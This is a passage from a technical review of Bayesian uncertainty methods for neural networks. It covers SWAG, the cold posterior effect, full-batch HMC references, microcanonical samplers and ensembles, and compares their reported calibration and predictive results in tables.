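4. Draw samples from a Gaussian with mean $\bar\theta$ and covariance $\frac12\big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\frac{1}{K-1}DD^{\top}\big)$.

The factor of one half is there because both terms already contain the variance of the weights. The term $DD^{\top}$ has rank at most $K$ and adds the correlations between weights that the diagonal leaves out. A sample needs only two random vectors,

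$$\theta=\bar\theta+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,D\,z_2,$$

where $z_1$ has a standard normal entry for each weight and $z_2$ has $K$ of them. With $K=20$, SWAG stores 22 copies of the weights, far less than a full covariance matrix would need.

Maddox and colleagues trained each network for 300 epochs, collected iterates after epoch 160 and averaged 30 samples at test time. The table gives the expected calibration error. The Laplace method in the last column fits a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of an approximate curvature matrix.

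| Data and network | SGD | SWAG, diagonal only | SWAG | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.048 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.040 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.038 |

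SWAG is better calibrated than plain SGD in every row, but it beats the Laplace method in only half of them. In two rows, the diagonal alone does better than the full version. The gain on unfamiliar classes was small. When networks were trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the divergence between their uncertainties on familiar and unfamiliar images was 3.31 for SWAG and 3.14 for plain SGD.

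The shape of the noise can make this Gaussian wrong. In the regression with two inputs, the iterates form a round cloud, while the posterior is ten times as wide along the flat weight as along the steep one. SWAG would fit the round cloud, and collecting more iterates wouldn't correct the shape. Maddox and colleagues give an example of a two-parameter valley in which SGD's iterates have the right shape, but they use isotropic noise and note that other noise would generally give a different distribution.

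The overall width of the Gaussian is also somewhat arbitrary, because it grows with the learning rate. The SWAG paper computed the learning rate that is best under Mandt and colleagues' theory and found it to be between about 1 and 4 for real networks, whereas people use 0.1 or less. By that theory, SWAG's variance would be at least ten times too small overall. But the theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss, whose Hessian would have no negative eigenvalues, and in a trained PreResNet-164 the eigenvalues ranged from −272 to 3,580.

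Other errors in the uncertainty estimates have little to do with the gradient noise. The Gaussian covers a single valley of the loss, and its covariance is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank at most $K$.

Some evidence suggests that SWAG gets the shape partly right. Along the main directions of its covariance, the loss rose more slowly where the fitted variance was larger, which wouldn't happen if the iterates had spread equally in every direction. This may be because the weights were still drifting along the flat directions and SWAG counted the drift as spread. The check also covers only directions along which the iterates moved a lot, so it can't detect flat directions that the noise never reached.

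### Cold posteriors

The posterior's full spread may not give the best predictions. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled from distributions proportional to $\exp(-U/T)$, where $U$ is the negative log-posterior, so $T=1$ gives the posterior itself. A temperature of 0.1 is equivalent to counting the data and the prior ten times, and would make a Gaussian posterior about three times narrower.

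For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy and log predictive density improved markedly below $T=0.1$, and the improvement held down to $T=0.0001$. At $T=1$ the averaged prediction was worse than that of a single network trained with SGD. A text model that classified IMDB film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called the improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect. They also found that many earlier papers with good results had used such temperatures, in one case because of a programming mistake.

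Wenzel and colleagues concluded that minibatch noise alone can't explain why the best temperature is below 1. The noise acts as extra heat, so a sampler set to $T=1$ runs hotter than that, and lowering the temperature might only correct for this. To test this explanation, they repeated the image experiment with batch sizes from 32 to 256. If the noise were the cause, the best temperature should have moved towards 1 as the batch grew. It stayed below 1 throughout, and the smallest batch, which has the most noise, gave the best log predictive density. They also noted that the anisotropy of the noise might help generalisation, but did not study this.

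I find this test fairly convincing, though even a batch of 256 is only 0.5% of the training set. Their comparison with an exact sampler doesn't add to it. They used tiny networks and synthetic data, without minibatches, so the comparison checks the error from finite steps but not from minibatch noise.

That left the prior and the likelihood. With the standard normal prior on the weights, a network drawn at random tended to predict the same few classes for every image, which is an odd assumption to make before seeing any data. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect, which grew with the size of the network. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior but did not settle the question.

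### A full-batch reference

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) removed minibatch noise by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the parameters a random push, lets them slide without friction over the negative log-posterior of the whole data set, and then accepts or rejects the point they reach. For a 20-layer residual network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. Three chains produced 720 samples and took over 60 million passes through the data on 512 specialised processors.

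They then compared this reference with methods that need less compute. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, which shows roughly how close a perfect method could get.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
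|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 |
| Single SGD network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 |
| SGHMC | 89.4 | 92.0 | 0.109 | 78.2 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 |

SGHMC is stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and its cyclical version repeatedly raises and lowers the step size to reach new regions. All the SGD-based samplers come much closer to HMC than a single network does, but none matches it. Deep ensembles, which aren't designed to sample from any distribution, do about as well as SGLD. According to the paper's text, they beat SGLD and SGHMC on total variation for ordinary test images, but in its figures they do slightly worse. The remaining gap between the samplers and HMC could come from minibatch noise or slow exploration, and this experiment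 can't distinguish between the two.

The last column distinguishes errors in the model from errors in the sampling. HMC is the most accurate sampler but does worst on corrupted images, so the prior or likelihood must be wrong. SGLD's sampling errors happen to improve its results there. HMC was better at detecting unfamiliar images, scoring 0.88 on photographs of house numbers against 0.85 for a deep ensemble, although a specialised method reached 0.99.

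A well-calibrated method does not necessarily approximate the posterior well. Deep ensembles were among the best calibrated methods, but SGLD matched HMC's confidence more closely, including HMC's tendency to be underconfident.

Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of a cold posterior effect. On the film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log predictive density of the temperatures they tried. When they reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without data augmentation, the effect disappeared, while batch normalisation made little difference. With augmentation, the network trains on many altered copies of each image, so the data arguably carry more information than the likelihood accounts for. A low temperature counts the data more than once, which may then be reasonable.

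This is a good explanation for the image models but not for the text model, whose likelihood Wenzel and colleagues described as already free of such complications. For the text model, the two teams also used different samplers and different priors, with variances of 1 and 1/40, and either difference could explain their disagreement. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, treats the effect as a sign of underfitting, and so also attributes it to the model rather than the sampler.

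HMC is a much better reference for predictions than for the distribution of the weights. By a standard diagnostic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 had mixed well, but some weights clearly hadn't.

### Microcanonical samplers on neural networks

Sommer and colleagues tested their microcanonical samplers, which are biased by anisotropic noise, on three regression data sets: airfoil noise, bike rentals and the energy use of buildings. The networks had about 700 weights. Every method ran ten chains, each started from a separately trained network, and kept 1,000 samples per chain. The reference was a full-batch microcanonical sampler with 60,000 steps per chain, and the minibatch methods used batches of 256. The main competitor was scale-adapted SGHMC, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

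The table gives the log predictive density, with the root-mean-square error in brackets. The density can be positive because the outputs are continuous.

| Method | Airfoil | Bike rentals | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch reference | 0.665 (0.152) | 0.226 (0.229) | 2.204 (0.032) |
| *Same number of steps* | | | |
| Scale-adapted SGHMC | −0.176 (0.265) | −0.092 (0.250) | 0.062 (0.113) |
| Microcanonical | 0.280 (0.185) | 0.132 (0.236) | 1.191 (0.045) |
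| Microcanonical, preconditioned | 0.438 (0.172) | 0.185 (0.231) | 1.666 (0.041) |
| *Same number of passes through the data* | | | |
| Scale-adapted SGHMC | 0.177 (0.214) | 0.145 (0.236) | 1.063 (0.053) |
| Microcanonical | 0.497 (0.166) | 0.167 (0.233) | 1.287 (0.046) |
| Microcanonical, preconditioned | 0.633 (0.151) | 0.221 (0.230) | 2.018 (0.038) |

The preconditioned sampler performed best among the minibatch methods throughout. Its advantage over the plain version is evidence that the shape of the noise matters in real networks. However, a preconditioner also changes how fast each weight moves, so part of the gain may come from faster exploration. The number of steps mattered about as much. On the airfoil data, the preconditioner raised the score by 0.16, and taking about four times as many steps raised it by another 0.20.

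Sommer and colleagues write that the preconditioned sampler closes the gap to the reference entirely. That is fair for the first two data sets, but on the energy data the sampler's 2.018 is well short of the reference's 2.204.

For larger networks they added the energy-based safeguard. On CIFAR-10, with an 11-million-parameter residual network and eight chains, the preconditioned sampler reached a log predictive density of −0.260, compared with −0.291 for scale-adapted SGHMC and −0.303 for the eight starting networks alone. SGLD with cyclical steps, an older method, reached −0.258, about the same as the preconditioned sampler.

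On a 22-million-parameter image transformer, the preconditioned sampler did slightly better than all the others (−0.771), but only at the best step size. With a step a third larger, it fell to −1.059, worse than not sampling at all (−0.986).

### Several starting points and larger models

The same experiments show how much sampling around one network contributes and how much starting in several places adds. The first row of the table gives the log predictive density of the residual network, using the preconditioned sampler and eight starting points. The second gives the perplexity of a small character-level language model, using scale-adapted SGHMC and four starting points. Perplexity is roughly the number of characters among which the model's prediction is split, so lower is better.

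| Model | One network | One network, sampled | Several networks | Several networks, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | −0.439 | −0.355 | −0.303 | −0.260 |
| Language model | 5.07 | 4.72 | 4.45 | 4.26 |

In both cases, several networks without sampling beat one network with it, and combining the two was best. This suggests that being confined to one valley harms the estimates more than any distortion within it. But sampling takes less compute. Sommer and colleagues recommend using about half the original training budget for it, whereas training seven more networks takes seven times the original budget.

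SWAG shows a similar pattern. On CIFAR-100, one SWAG run had a log predictive density of −0.660, better than an ensemble of three ordinary networks (−0.692) but worse than one of five (−0.648). Three SWAG runs combined reached −0.618. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also concludes that combining SWAG runs from different starting points closes much of the gap to deep ensembles.

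In a separate test on 30 classification data sets, *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) found much smaller gains from sampling. It started both samplers from the members of deep ensembles. The preconditioned microcanonical sampler improved the log predictive density by 0.07% to 0.42%, compared with 14% for the residual network above. Scale-adapted SGHMC was never significantly better than the ensemble and was significantly worse in three of six settings. An extensive search found no sampler settings that let SGHMC move away from its starting point without making the predictions worse.

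Short runs also hurt SGLD. It performed poorly on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers in *VIKING* (2025), which ran it for 300 epochs, whereas Izmailov and colleagues had run it for 10,000. In *VIKING*'s comparison, an ensemble of five networks predicted best but was not the best calibrated. SWAG remains weak on unfamiliar inputs. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) tested it on hospital records and found it competitive on patients like those in the training data, but it scored 0.63 at recognising newborns, who were not in that data, against 0.80 for the paper's own method.

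For larger language models, much of the recent evidence concerns ensembles. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the uncertainty that more data or a larger model could remove into a part that an ensemble reveals and a part that it misses. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the missed part shrinks faster, so the ensemble reveals a growing share of this uncertainty.

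Sampling only a small part of the model reduces the computation needed. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) samples only the final linear layer of RoBERTa, a language model, and keeps all the other weights fixed. Because the inputs to that layer are fixed, the usual classification loss has a single valley, so the sampler can't get stuck in the wrong one. However, the predictions leave out uncertainty about the rest of the network.
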